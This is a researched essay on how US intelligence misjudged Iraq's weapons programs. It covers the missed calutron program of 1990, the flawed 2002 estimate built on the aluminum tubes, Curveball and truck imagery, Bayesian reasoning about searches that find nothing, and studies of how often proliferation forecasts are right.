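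The calutron program left fewer such clues. Its vacuum parts and electronics were ordinary laboratory goods. Iraq's State Electric Establishment ordered iron cores for the magnets from a European foundry in a rough shape that would not look suspicious, and Iraqi factories machined them into their final form. Davis and Kay leave open whether the quantity of these purchases should have alarmed anyone.

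Similarly, in 1949 American analysts had good evidence of a Soviet heavy-water program, but the Soviets were making their first plutonium in a graphite reactor. In both cases, finding one real route to a bomb seems to have made analysts less likely to look for another.

### What routine inspections covered

Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had promised not to build nuclear weapons and had accepted IAEA inspections. Inspectors visited Iraq throughout the 1980s, but their job was to check the nuclear material that Iraq had declared, and they did not search for secret plants. The IAEA could call for a special inspection but had never done so. Davis and Kay found no record that any treaty member had asked for one in Iraq.

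Iraqi scientists took advantage of this at Tuwaitha, the country's main nuclear research center. Inspectors checked two research reactors there while the scientists developed calutrons on the same site. At one of the reactors, the scientists also secretly produced about 3 grams of plutonium using a fuel bundle supplied only for display. That was far too little for a bomb, but it let them practice. The Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile* adds that they irradiated uranium in the reactor on and off to avoid discovery during inspections.

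Intelligence agencies had satellite photographs but could not enter Iraqi sites. They might have told the IAEA's inspectors, who could enter, where to look. But the IAEA's directors had a policy of not working with intelligence agencies, so the inspectors did not have the photographs.

From the air, Tarmiya did not look like a secret weapons plant. The Iraqis had buried the power lines that fed it, and it had no air defenses or rings of fencing, because the whole surrounding area was a military exclusion zone. Davis and Kay suggest that American sympathy for Iraq during its war with Iran in the 1980s may also have reduced the pressure to look harder.

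After the war, the inspectors had intelligence leads and, at least on paper, the right to go anywhere in the country. Both helped them find the program, but they also needed luck. Without the defector and the seized records, they would have had much more trouble showing what the buildings were for.

### The crash program of 1990

For more than four years, even these inspections missed a crash program to build a single bomb from reactor fuel. Iraq's leaders had ordered it in August 1990, shortly after the invasion of Kuwait. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq's Rush to Get Nuclear Bomb for Gulf War Disclosed*, they wanted the bomb by April 1991. The program came to light after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's military industries, defected to Jordan in August 1995. To lessen the impact of what he might reveal, Iraq handed over more than 500,000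 pages of hidden documents, which disclosed the program.

The plan avoided the slowest part of building a bomb, because other countries had already enriched the fuel. Iraq's unused reactor fuel contained about 12.6 kilograms of uranium-235, most of it in fuel enriched to 80 percent. About 36 kilograms more was in fuel that had already been in a reactor, and its radioactivity made it harder to process. Iraqi chemists were to extract the uranium at Tuwaitha, and engineers were to build 50 centrifuges to enrich part of it further.

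By January 1991 the Iraqis were ready to begin extracting uranium from the unused fuel, but coalition bombing then destroyed the equipment at Tuwaitha. FAS, drawing on IAEA reports, says a successful program could have yielded enough uranium for one low-yield bomb by the end of 1991, but that Iraqi scientists did not expect to assemble the bomb before the end of 1992. Albright thinks an explosive device might have been possible by the summer or end of 1991. A missile warhead would have taken much longer. Inspectors found no sign of real progress on the 50 centrifuges.

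The American agencies made their late-1990s estimate while this work was going on. Feuerwerger's article described the route that same month, so it was publicly known, but outsiders lacked evidence that Saddam had chosen it. Analysts could have estimated how soon Iraq might have a crude bomb if it seized the fuel, as the British had done for India in 1965. That warning would have been useful even to people who doubted that he would try.

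### Biological and chemical weapons

Analysts did better on Iraq's biological program, at least on whether it existed. American defense analysts wrote in *Iraqi Military Developments Through 1992* that Iraq might soon have biological weapons, if it did not have them already, and named anthrax and botulinum toxin as the most likely agents.

Both guesses were right. After Kamel's defection, Iraq admitted that it had filled at least 50 bombs with anthrax and 100 with botulinum toxin before the war, according to the Los Angeles Times. It had also loaded biological agents into 25 missile warheads. Iraq had also produced aflatoxin, a poison from a fungus that grows on peanuts and corn, but the analysts had not listed it. They had said they were unsure how far the program had got, and they did not know its scale or whether the weapons were ready.

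They knew most about chemical weapons. The same defense assessment described Iraq as one of the largest producers in the Third World, able to make 3,000 tons of mustard and nerve agents a year. UN inspectors later found one of the most extensive chemical weapons capabilities in the developing world, and Iraq declared that it had produced more than 200,000 chemical munitions, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2002). The production rate and the munitions count can't be compared directly, but both indicate a very large program.

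Iraq had used chemical weapons in its war with Iran, so analysts did not have to infer their existence from purchases or buildings. Even so, American analysts admitted in *Iraqi Chemical Warheads*, a declassified answer from 1991, that they did not know for certain which agent Iraq had put in its missile warheads.

### How close was Iraq to a bomb?

Soon after the war, people made alarming claims about how close Iraq had been to a bomb. In July 1991, the Los Angeles Times commentary *If Iraq Can Go Nuclear, Any Third-Rate Power Can* reported that knowledgeable people believed Iraq would have tested one before the end of that year. A year later, Davis and Kay estimated that Iraq had been 18 to 30 months away from having enough material for one bomb, or between mid-1992 and mid-1993 if counted from the start of the bombing in January 1991.

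Their forecast assumed Tarmiya would work as designed, and they admitted they did not know whether it would have. Eight large separators were running when the war began, and Iraq had been installing about one a month. At that pace, installing the other 62 would have taken until early 1996, although Iraq planned to work about twice as fast.

Albright later studied the monthly progress reports that inspectors had seized in Baghdad, which show that the program was struggling. In its best month, November 1990, Tarmiya produced about 150 grams of uranium enriched to 4 percent, about 5 percent of what eight separators should have made. The ion sources kept failing, and the beams were too weak.

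Inspectors had at first been more optimistic about the machines' performance, partly because they misread an Iraqi term. Iraq had given the calutrons at Tuwaitha an "availability" of 35 percent. The inspectors thought this meant that the machines ran at full output 35 percent of the time, but the Iraqis meant the share of each run that a machine spent collecting uranium, however little it collected. Albright calculates that these machines ran at their design current only about 15 percent of the time in 1990.

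Over the whole life of the program, the calutrons produced about 1,300 grams of enriched uranium:

| Site | Enriched uranium produced | Average enrichment |
|---|---|---|
| Tuwaitha | about 640 grams | 7.2 percent |
| Tarmiya | about 685 grams | 4 percent |

All of this contained roughly 74 grams of uranium-235, while the 15 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium that Iraq wanted would have contained about 14 kilograms. Only 7.3 grams of the total was enriched above 20 percent, the usual threshold for highly enriched uranium. Khidhir Hamza, a senior official in the program, told Albright that the Iraqis made those few grams partly to quiet critics of Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, the physicist in charge.

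These quantities show that Iraq had very little bomb material in January 1991, but not how long it would have needed to make more. A plant still under development may produce almost nothing until its engineers solve a few problems, and then produce a great deal. Albright thinks Iraq would eventually have got the calutrons to work. He calculates that it could not have made its first 15 kilograms from natural uranium before mid-1993, even if the machines had performed as designed, and that technical problems would probably have added at least a year or two. Iraq might have finished sooner if it had started from slightly enriched uranium, but it had failed to buy any in secret and had not diverted the stock it held under IAEA inspection. Davis and Kay's range is therefore close to Albright's best case.

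The bomb itself was also unfinished. In April 1992, weapon designers from four nuclear powers reviewed the seized documents for the IAEA. According to FAS, they concluded that bottlenecks could have delayed a working bomb by at least three years if Iraq had kept to its original approach. The Wisconsin Project, by contrast, says Iraq had a successful design and lacked only the fissile material. But the inspectors who visited Iraq in October 1991 reported that Iraq did not yet have a practical system, if the Iraqis' own account was accurate.

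Some Iraqi scientists thought Iraq had been further from a bomb. Imad Khadduri, who worked on the program, wrote in 2003 that Iraq would have needed at least several years. He told the Associated Press (2003) that a 1990 report to Saddam had used clever wording to make a couple of grams of enriched uranium look like a couple of kilograms. Abdel Mehdi Talib, dean of sciences at Baghdad University, compared the effort to "building sand castles".

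These scientists spoke after the American invasion of 2003, and Khadduri wanted to show that Washington had exaggerated the Iraqi threat, so they had a reason to make the old program look weak. But the seized production records support Khadduri on the calutrons, and his "several years" fits Albright's dates better than it fits the claims of 1991.

If Khadduri is right about the report to Saddam, good espionage could have led American analysts to overestimate the program's progress. A spy who copied the report would have given them an authentic but misleading document from the top of the program. Jaffar later gave IAEA inspectors the impression that his team had solved many of the problems with starting and running the separators, which contributed to the inspectors' high early estimates of Tarmiya's output.

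The error in the November 1990 date thus depends on what would have happened without the war. If Iraq had made enough uranium for a bomb in 1994 or 1995, as Albright's analysis suggests, the agencies' date was perhaps two to five years too late. If the crash program had succeeded, the error would have been larger. But if the calutrons had kept failing and Iraq had fallen back on centrifuges, the estimate might have been about right. The CIA's *Iraq* (2002), which could draw on reports from more than seven years of inspections, still judged that the prewar centrifuge program had been on course to produce enough uranium for a weapon by the mid-to-late 1990s.

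The war stopped the work, so there was no test, like the Soviet one in August 1949, to show when Iraq would have had a bomb. Whatever that date would have been, the agencies underestimated the program's scale and methods. They had detected no formal, coordinated program when Iraq had one that employed thousands of people at more than twenty sites, and they had missed the enrichment method it relied on most.

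## Why did analysts conclude in 2002 that Iraq was rebuilding its weapons programs?

American intelligence agencies missed most of Iraq's nuclear program in 1990. In October 2002 they made the opposite error when their National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*, reported weapons programs that no longer existed. A senator had requested the estimate on 9 September, with Congress about to vote on the use of force. Analysts had about three weeks to produce it, though an NIE usually takes several months.

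After the invasion of March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group (ISG) searched the country for weapons and questioned Iraqi officials and scientists. The WMD Commission, in its *Case Study*, compared the estimate with what the group found:

| Program | The agencies' judgment in October 2002 | Stated confidence | The Iraq Survey Group's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Iraq was rebuilding its program and would probably have a weapon within the decade, though hardly before 2007 to 2009 | Moderate | Iraq had not tried to restore the program after 1991, and its ability to do so had decayed |
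| Biological | Iraq had biological weapons and mobile plants for making agents, and most of the program was larger and more advanced than before 1991 | High | Iraq destroyed its weapons, and probably its remaining agents, in 1991 and 1992, and there were no mobile plants |
| Chemical | Iraq had resumed production and probably held 100 to 500 metric tons of agents | High that it had agents | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991, and there was no credible sign of new production |

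The agencies also thought Iraq was developing small drones, probably to spread biological agents. The ISG found the drones were for reconnaissance and electronic warfare. The agencies were right that Iraq was building missiles that could fly farther than the 150 kilometers the UN allowed, but wrong to think it had kept a few dozen of its old Scud missiles.

Most of these judgments were recent. In December 2000 the agencies had seen no major steps toward a new nuclear program. In early 2002 they still put Iraq's chemical stocks at 10 to 100 tons and did not think that large-scale production had resumed. They had long assumed that Iraq was hiding something, and the commission thought this assumption reasonable, because Iraq's government had used chemical weapons and repeatedly deceived inspectors. In about two years, the agencies went from "could have" to "has", mainly because of a shipment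 of aluminum tubes in the nuclear case, one Iraqi informant in the biological case, and trucks in satellite photographs in the chemical case.

### The aluminum tubes

In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes of high-strength aluminum alloy, and they obtained samples after a shipment was seized overseas. The CIA concluded that Iraq wanted the tubes for the rotors, or spinning parts, of gas centrifuges. The Department of Energy, which has most of the US government's nuclear expertise, thought they were more likely bodies for the Nasser 81, an 81-millimeter Iraqi artillery rocket.

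The evidence that the tubes were for rockets was strong, and the agencies could have checked it at the time. The tubes had the same diameter, wall thickness and alloy as those Iraq was using for its Nasser 81 rockets in 1996, when it declared them to inspectors. The Department of Energy had circulated the rocket's dimensions within the government in August 2001.

But the CIA took its advice on rockets from the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, whose specialists judged that the tubes' walls were too thick for a rocket and their tolerances (the permitted deviations from the exact size) too strict. The center's two main rocket analysts later told the commission that they had not known the dimensions of the Nasser 81, or the tolerances of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied and of comparable American ones. A CIA officer suggested getting the Italian specifications, but the agency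 refused in early September 2002, saying it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges.

Every agency agreed that the tubes could work in a centrifuge. Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that they would enrich uranium, but badly. The centrifuge Iraq had built with German help before 1991 had four to five times the capacity. With the new tubes, Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges to make material for one bomb a year, and it was trying to buy enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000. An army can easily use up that many tubes as rockets, but the Department of Energy pointed out that no country seeking a bomb had ever run that many centrifuges.

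The CIA's analysts replied that Iraq would build what it could, even if the design was poor. They compared the tubes to the rotors of the Beams centrifuge, an old design that Iraq had worked on before 1991. The Department of Energy answered that Beams himself had never got his design to work beyond a pilot plant. The CIA's point was sensible, since analysts in 1990 had overlooked Iraq's calutrons partly because better methods existed. But the fact that Iraq might settle for a bad centrifuge gave no reason to think that these tubes were for one.

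The agencies also saw signs of a nuclear purpose in details that had ordinary explanations. They noted in the NIE that Iraq was willing to pay up to $17.50 a tube, which they considered high, but an American manufacturer quoted the Department of Energy $19.27 for a similar tube with looser tolerances. The CIA thought the strict tolerances pointed to centrifuges, but Iraq had used stricter ones for its earlier centrifuges. Iraqi engineers would also have had to rework the tubes heavily to make rotors, so there was little point in paying for precision first.

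The Iraq Survey Group (ISG) concluded that the tubes were for rockets. The rockets had been inaccurate, and the engineers worked for a rigid manager who demanded quick results. They tightened the tubes' specifications, hoping this would help, without studying the cause of the inaccuracy. This doesn't fully explain the tight specifications, because shortly before the war Iraq was accepting cruder homemade tubes for the same rockets. But Iraq already owned 500 tons of aluminum shafts 120 millimeters in diameter. Those wider shafts would have suited a centrifuge better than the tubes, yet Iraq was using them in its rocket work.

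In the NIE, only the State Department's intelligence bureau rejected the conclusion that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. It thought the evidence showed "at most, a limited" effort. The Department of Energy disagreed about the tubes but accepted the conclusion because Iraq had tried to buy magnets and balancing machines, had brought some of its nuclear scientists back together, and was reportedly looking for uranium in Africa.

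The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency would not have reached the conclusion without the tubes. A reader who trusted the Department of Energy about the tubes and the CIA about the other evidence would therefore have agreed with the State Department. The NIE's wording, "most agencies," concealed this. A Department of Energy analyst later told the commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war and say" that Iraq was not rebuilding.

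The African evidence consisted mainly of reports that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq 500 tons of uranium, which rested on forged documents. Copies reached the US embassy in Rome in October 2002, and the State Department's analysts soon doubted them, but the CIA did not examine them for months. President Bush referred to Iraq's search for African uranium in his January 2003 State of the Union address. When the IAEA received the documents, it recognized the forgery immediately. One document mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. Apart from the Department of Energy, the agencies had given the African reports little weight in the NIE, so the forgery did more to mislead the public than to cause the analysts' error.

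### Curveball

Most of the evidence for Iraqi biological weapons came from an Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who was seeking asylum abroad. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and passed his statements to the Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. He claimed that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile plants, that he had worked on the project, and that he had been present in 1998 when an accident killed 12 workers.

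CIA analysts found the story technically detailed and plausible. It also explained why inspectors had never found a biological weapons plant in operation, since Iraq could have moved the plants out of their way.

The foreign service refused to let American intelligence officers question Curveball, saying that he would not speak to Americans. An American met him once, in May 2000, for an inconclusive test of whether he had been exposed to a biological agent or vaccinated against one. The American noticed that Curveball seemed to have a hangover and that he spoke excellent English, although the foreign service had given his lack of English as a reason for refusing meetings.

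The Defense Intelligence Agency did not try to check whether Curveball was telling the truth. Its officers considered themselves a "conduit" and thought that judging his credibility was the analysts' job. But analysts can only judge whether a story is consistent and technically possible, and a chemical engineer like Curveball could invent one that was both. The analysts called him "credible" in the NIE, apparently meaning that his story was technically plausible, though few readers would have understood the word that way.

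The agencies cited three other sources for the mobile plants, but each had supplied only one report. One took back his story in October 2003. Another came through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group opposed to Saddam Hussein. The Defense Intelligence Agency issued a notice in May 2002 that this source was a fabricator but did not withdraw his report, and analysts used it again two months later.

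Satellite photographs also contradicted Curveball. They showed a wall about six feet high across the route he said the mobile plants used to enter and leave one site. Analysts discounted this evidence, suggesting that the Iraqis might have put up a temporary wall to deceive American satellites.

In the autumn of 2002 a CIA division chief asked the foreign service's representative for a meeting with Curveball. By the division chief's account, the representative told him that Curveball was "crazy", had suffered a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator, and that the service would officially deny saying so. At a CIA meeting on 19 December, one of the division's officers argued against relying on Curveball. She said that the supposed confirmation of his story showed only that he had been to the places he described, not that anyone made weapons there. The agency's biological weapons analyst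 defended him, and the official in charge sided with the analyst as the person who knew the case best.

After the invasion, analysts went to Iraq to check the story of Curveball, the Iraqi defector who had described mobile biological weapons plants. His employer had fired him in 1995, the year he said the secret project began there. The people he had named as its designers had never heard of him, and travel records showed he was abroad during the accident he claimed to have witnessed. CIA officers finally questioned him in March 2004, and he could not explain why a wall blocked the route he said the trucks had used. The agency withdrew his reports two months later. Coalition forces had also found two trailers that the CIA called probable biological weapons plants, but they were almost certainly built to make hydrogen.

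### Trucks and the chemical weapons estimate

From March 2002, satellite photographs showed trucks moving cargo to and from Iraqi ammunition depots. Some were the same type of truck that had accompanied chemical weapons in the late 1980s and during the Gulf War, so analysts inferred that these shipments contained chemical weapons. Because there were so many shipments, they concluded that the army already had the weapons and that Iraq must therefore have made more in the past year. Both conclusions depended on the inference about the cargo. When imagery analysts reviewed one of the most suspicious sites after the 2003 war, they concluded that the activity had been ordinary maintenance and supply.

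Even the increase in truck traffic may not have been real. In March 2002 the United States expanded its satellite coverage of Baghdad and suspected weapons sites, and began regularly photographing depots it had rarely photographed before. Analysts may have seen more trucks only because they had more pictures, and many of them did not know that the coverage had expanded.

Analysts based the stockpile figure of 100 to 500 tons mainly on gaps in Iraq's accounts. The lower figure came from an earlier estimate of what Iraq might have kept from before 1991, and the upper one partly from the size of its stocks before the Gulf War. Nobody had seen the stockpile, and analysts admitted in the NIE that they had "little specific information" about it.

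Analysts also excused errors by informants whose reports supported their views. One defector claimed that Iraq had built a combined nuclear, biological and chemical weapon. Analysts considered this absurd but still accepted his claim that Iraq had learned to stabilize the nerve agent VX. Another informant said that a castor oil factory could be used to make sarin. Castor beans can yield the poison ricin but not sarin, so analysts took the report to mean that the factory could make both.

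Curveball's reports also influenced the chemical weapons estimate. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq had little left of its chemical program. Curveball's reports reversed that shift, because the analysts reasoned that a government hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. The three estimates therefore supported each other less than readers might have thought.

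### How the doubts disappeared

The National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) contained some serious warnings that were easy to miss. On page 13, after stating twice that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, the agencies admitted that they knew even less about the program than they had before the Gulf War.

The CIA released a public version, known as the white paper, a week before the vote in Congress. Jessica Mathews and Jeff Miller compared it with the NIE in the Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004). They found that the CIA had removed "we judge" or "we assess" from five main findings. For example, the agencies assessed in the NIE that Iraq had resumed making chemical agents, but the white paper presented this as a fact.

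The white paper also left out the dissents of the State Department, the Department of Energy and the Air Force, and referred instead to what "most analysts" believed. It had no table of confidence levels, so readers could not see that the agencies had low confidence in their ability to predict when Saddam would use such weapons. The CIA also added that Iraq might be able to deliver biological weapons against the American homeland. Some changes made the threat seem smaller, such as the omission of the agencies' view that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered biological agents.

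Some of the differences between the public paper and the NIE may have come from clumsy editing. The White House had asked for the public paper in May 2002, four months before the Senate asked for the NIE, and officials wrote the two separately. The commission found that phrases such as "we assess" were lost when officials tried to make the documents match. Clumsy editing does not easily explain the missing dissents or the new wording about the homeland.

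Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. He and his staff had spent days at the CIA removing doubtful claims from the speech, but nobody told them about the doubts over Curveball. The CIA division chief says he warned the agency's deputy director, John McLaughlin, and later mentioned the problem to George Tenet in a phone call the night before the speech. Both men deny this. The commission was confident that McLaughlin had heard of the doubts but could not establish how much he had heard. An official who knew about the fabrication notice on the Iraqi National Congress source attended two of the preparatory meetings but did not realize that the draft relied on that source.

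In the speech, Powell described Curveball, without naming him, as an eyewitness to the fatal accident. He called 100 to 500 tons of chemical agents a "conservative estimate". He did tell the Council that experts disagreed about the aluminum tubes, so the public at least heard about that dispute.

### Did political pressure change the judgments?

The commission questioned the analysts closely, and all of them said political pressure had not changed their judgments. The CIA's ombudsman for politicization had reached the same conclusion. He thought the Iraq analysts had been under more pressure than any others in the agency's history, but that the pressure was to produce a lot of work quickly, not to reach a particular answer.

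The timing partly supports them. The biological estimate began to rise in 2000, before George W. Bush took office, and the CIA formed its view of the tubes in 2001. But the chemical estimate rose only in 2002, when many analysts already thought war was inevitable. They leaned towards the worst case because American troops might soon face whatever weapons Iraq had, but did not explain this to readers of the NIE.

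People also don't always know why they find a conclusion convincing. The commission's own evidence includes the Department of Energy's reluctance to dissent and statements from CIA analysts that their managers rewarded judgments that fitted the consensus. Two analysts who pressed for corrections after the war said they had to leave their unit.

The national intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia told the commission of a "zeitgeist", a general official interest in Iraqi weapons. He added that he did not see how analysts could have drawn a different conclusion from the evidence they had. Paul Pillar, who held that post from 2000 to 2005, later became a prominent critic of the government's use of intelligence. He argued in "Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq", a 2006 article in *Foreign Affairs*, that the administration had used intelligence to justify a decision it had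 already made. He wrote that analysts knew which findings their superiors would welcome, and that this could influence them without anyone giving an order.

Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues (2005), former senior intelligence officers who reviewed the case for the CIA, are more doubtful that politics caused the errors. In *Issues for the US Intelligence Community*, they say they think policymakers mostly deferred to the agencies on technical questions about weapons. But they also report that policymakers paid little attention to the agencies' largely accurate analysis of what would happen in Iraq after Saddam. This supports Pillar's view that officials used the intelligence that suited them.

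The commission and Pillar disagree less than they seem to. The commission looked for analysts who had changed their conclusions under pressure, and its mandate did not cover how policymakers used the intelligence. Pillar was concerned with that use and with influence that analysts might not notice. Pressure is a poor explanation for why the CIA first accepted the evidence from the tubes and Curveball, but it better explains why so few people rechecked that evidence as war approached.

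### Why Iraq behaved as if it had something to hide

After the Gulf War, the UN said it would lift economic sanctions only once Iraq had disarmed. Saddam at first declared only some of his weapons and hid the rest, expecting the inspections to be short and ineffective. They turned out to be much more thorough, and in July 1991 he ordered his son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, to destroy large numbers of the hidden weapons so that inspectors would not find them.

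Iraq's later denials were true but very hard to prove, because only a handful of people knew of the decision to destroy the weapons, and the Iraqis had carried it out without inspectors present or adequate records. They also went on hiding documents and some equipment. When Iraq released many papers after Kamel's defection in 1995, the inspectors took them as proof of how much it had been hiding.

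Even an accurate record could make Iraq look worse. In 1998 inspectors found an Iraqi air force document showing that Iraq had used fewer chemical munitions against Iran than the inspectors had thought, which meant more were unaccounted for. Iraqi officials increased the suspicion by refusing to let the inspectors keep the document.

According to the ISG, Saddam also did not want Iran to know how weak he was. He needed the UN to believe he had disarmed, but thought it dangerous for his neighbors to be sure of it. His officials sometimes obstructed inspectors even when there was nothing to find, because thorough inspections would have revealed that Iraq had no banned weapons. Before the war, one informant told the Americans that Iraq would never admit to having none, because doing so would be suicidal in the Middle East.

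If Saddam was bluffing, he did it through his behavior, since his government always said publicly that it had destroyed the weapons. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer puts more weight on the difficulty of confessing. In *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), she argues that Iraqi leaders feared that admitting past deceptions would bring more suspicion and punishment instead of relief from sanctions. They also struggled to make their subordinates cooperate with inspectors. Her account better explains why Iraq looked evasive even when it was trying to comply. Both motives could have been at work, and either would have led a country without weapons to behave in much the same way.

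Many senior Iraqis were deceived too. Saddam surprised his generals in December 2002 by telling them that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. Some still believed in March 2003 that he was holding chemical weapons in reserve. An American spy among them could have honestly reported that the weapons existed.

### What finding nothing proves

Several informants told the Americans before the war that Iraq had no banned weapons, and inspectors had found no conclusive evidence of any after 1996. Analysts tended to treat both as signs of how well Iraq was hiding its weapons. Simple arithmetic shows where this reasoning went wrong.

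In a hypothetical group of 100 countries, half have a secret program, so the chance that any one of them has a program is 50 percent. Inspectors search all 100. They find 80 percent of the programs that exist and never report one that doesn't, so they find 40 programs and miss 10. They find nothing in 60 countries, which are the 50 without a program and the 10 whose programs they missed. The chance that any one of these 60 has a program is therefore about 17 percent.

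If inspectors find only 20 percent of well-hidden programs, they will miss 40 of the 50 countries that have one. They will find nothing in 90 countries, 40 of which have a program, so the chance that a country has a program when inspectors find nothing there is about 44 percent.

If *p* is the probability, before a search, that a program exists and *d* is the chance that the search would detect it if it did, the probability after finding nothing is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). This is never higher than *p*, and it equals *p* when the search has no chance of success.

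The analysts had some excuse for not changing their minds when searches found nothing. Someone who starts out 90 percent sure that a program exists, and thinks a search would find it only 20 percent of the time, should still be about 88 percent sure after one failed search. But someone who starts out 50 percent sure should be only about 25 percent sure after five failed searches, if each had an independent 20 percent chance of finding the program. If the same method of concealment would defeat all five, the later searches add little evidence.

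In a memorandum for a senior official, the CIA wrote of the mobile plants that "years of fruitless searches" by UN inspectors "indicate they are well hidden." The failed searches did suggest that any plants were well hidden, but they also made it less likely that the plants existed, which the CIA ignored. Suppose inspectors search 100 countries, 50 of which have programs. In 25 of those, the program is well hidden and a search has a 20 percent chance of finding it. In the other 25, it is badly hidden and the chance is 80 percent. The inspectors will miss 20 of the well-hidden programs and 5 of the others, so any program they miss is probably well hidden. But they will also find nothing in the 50 countries without programs. Only 25 of the 75 countries where they find nothing have a program, so a failed search lowers the chance of a program from a half to a third.

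Iraq said that the aluminum tubes were for rockets. It would have said so whether it was telling the truth or secretly building centrifuges, so the denial should not have changed anyone's estimate. But the National Ground Intelligence Center called it "a poorly disguised cover story" and counted it as evidence for centrifuges.

The dimensions of the tubes were much better evidence than Iraq's denial, because Iraq had declared the same dimensions five years before the agencies noticed the tubes. Jaffar, who had run Iraq's enrichment program before 1991, told the ISG that matching the tubes to an old rocket as an excuse would have been of little use, because Iraq had trouble importing anything. An exact match was therefore more likely if the tubes were for rockets, and it should have lowered the estimated chance that they were for enrichment. The wall at Curveball's site should likewise have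 lowered confidence in him, because explaining it away required assuming, without evidence, that Iraq had built a false wall to fool satellites.

Obstructing inspectors is some evidence of a secret weapons program, because a guilty government probably does it more often than an innocent one. The strength of that evidence depends on how often an innocent government would obstruct them too. Suppose analysts start with a 50 percent probability of guilt, and a guilty government would obstruct inspectors 90 percent of the time. If an innocent one would do so 30 percent of the time, obstruction raises the probability of guilt to 75 percent. If an innocent one would do so 70 percent of the time, because it fears its neighbors or has old lies to protect, the probability rises only to 56 percent.

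The agencies had not thought carefully about that second figure. According to the *Case Study*, in the twelve years after the Gulf War they produced no paper on whether Saddam might have destroyed his weapons. The national intelligence officer for the region said it would have been very hard to publish the idea even as an exercise in arguing the other side. The commission doubted such a paper would have changed the agencies' conclusion, but thought the agencies might have questioned the evidence from the tubes and Curveball more rigorously if they had considered the possibility.

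## How often are such estimates wrong, and does correcting one error cause the opposite one?

Historians know a great deal about the Soviet bomb and the two Iraqi cases because the estimates were badly wrong. After a failure, legislators hold hearings and presidents appoint commissions, which publish documents that would otherwise have stayed secret. Correct estimates don't prompt such inquiries. Bollfrass, writing for Good Authority, thinks this is why scholars, journalists and politicians have a lower opinion of the agencies' nuclear work than it deserves. Famous failures show how errors arise but not how often. Friedman and Zeckhauser quote a scholar who said that "no one knows" how bad the record is.

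Several researchers have checked old estimates against what happened. Their results range from more than 90 percent correct to mostly wrong, and much of the difference comes from what they chose to count.

### American estimates of nuclear intentions

In *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, Miller (2021) collected close to 200 judgments from American National Intelligence Estimates made between 1957 and 1966 about whether particular countries intended to acquire nuclear weapons. The estimates normally looked ten years ahead. Miller counted a judgment as correct if the analysts gave an event better than even odds and it happened within the forecast period, or gave it worse than even odds and it did not happen. Close to 80 percent were correct. He left out another 54 judgments, about a fifth of the total, because words such as "could" or "might" meant that no outcome could have proved them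 wrong.

This average conceals a sudden improvement. Miller's *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"* gives 39 percent correct in 1957, 56 percent in 1958 and 92 percent in 1960. The percentages in the appendix also make it possible to work out how many errors of each kind the analysts made:

| | 1957–1958 | 1960–1966 |
|---|---|---|
| Testable judgments | 43 | 156 |
| Correct | 21 (49 percent) | 135 (87 percent) |
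| False positives: analysts wrongly expected a country to seek weapons | 18 | 8 |
| False negatives: analysts wrongly expected it not to | 4 | 13 |

In the first two estimates, someone who always predicted that no country would seek nuclear weapons would have been right 25 times out of 43, more often than the analysts were. The analysts were also far too sure of themselves. Only 6 of the 14 judgments they stated as certainties in those years were true. From 1960 on, 29 of 31 such judgments were true.

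Miller concludes that the agencies learned from their early failures. In an appendix, he tests several other explanations and finds them weak. President Kennedy gave nuclear proliferation more attention than Eisenhower had, but the estimates had improved before he took office. The first American spy satellites mostly photographed countries other than those where the estimates improved. The membership of the board that supervised the estimates changed a good deal between 1957 and 1958 but not noticeably between 1958 and 1960, when accuracy rose most.

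The improvement was concentrated in countries that the agencies had named as intelligence targets in 1958. For these countries the Brier score, where lower is better, fell from 0.52 to 0.065. The early judgments were much worse than saying 50 percent every time, which scores 0.25. For the other countries the improvement was small, and hard to distinguish from chance once Miller controlled for other differences between countries.

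Most of the ten-year forecasts from 1957 and 1958 still had years to run in 1960, so analysts could not yet have known how accurate those forecasts were. The analysts more likely improved because their agencies had learned more about the countries they were assessing.

Most of those countries were fairly open. Estimates in the 1950s wrongly attributed nuclear ambitions to Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany at least twice each. All except Sweden were American allies, and American diplomats could talk to the officials who would make the decision. Miller's method also does not measure whether estimates got a program's pace right. By his rules, the 1948 judgment that the Soviets were trying to build an atomic bomb would count as correct, although the analysts had the date wrong by about four years.

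### Why other counts disagree

The political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount found a much worse record. Their conference paper *Misunderestimation* (2006) covers 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons. It concludes that the United States overestimated these programs much more often than it underestimated them or got them right, mainly because of the influence of policy. *Weapons grade*, Koch's magazine article about Montgomery's research, reports that nine of the 16 programs were overestimated, including those of Libya, North Korea and Iran. Montgomery told Koch that American warnings about North Korea became more ominous as relations between the two countries worsened.

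North Korea also shows how such a count can go out of date. When Koch was writing in 2010, the American claim that North Korea had built up a program to enrich uranium with centrifuges looked dubious. That November, the North Koreans showed American visitors a modern plant that they said held 2,000 centrifuges. The plant makes it harder to call the American claim an overestimate, though it does not prove that the program was as advanced in 2002 as American officials said.

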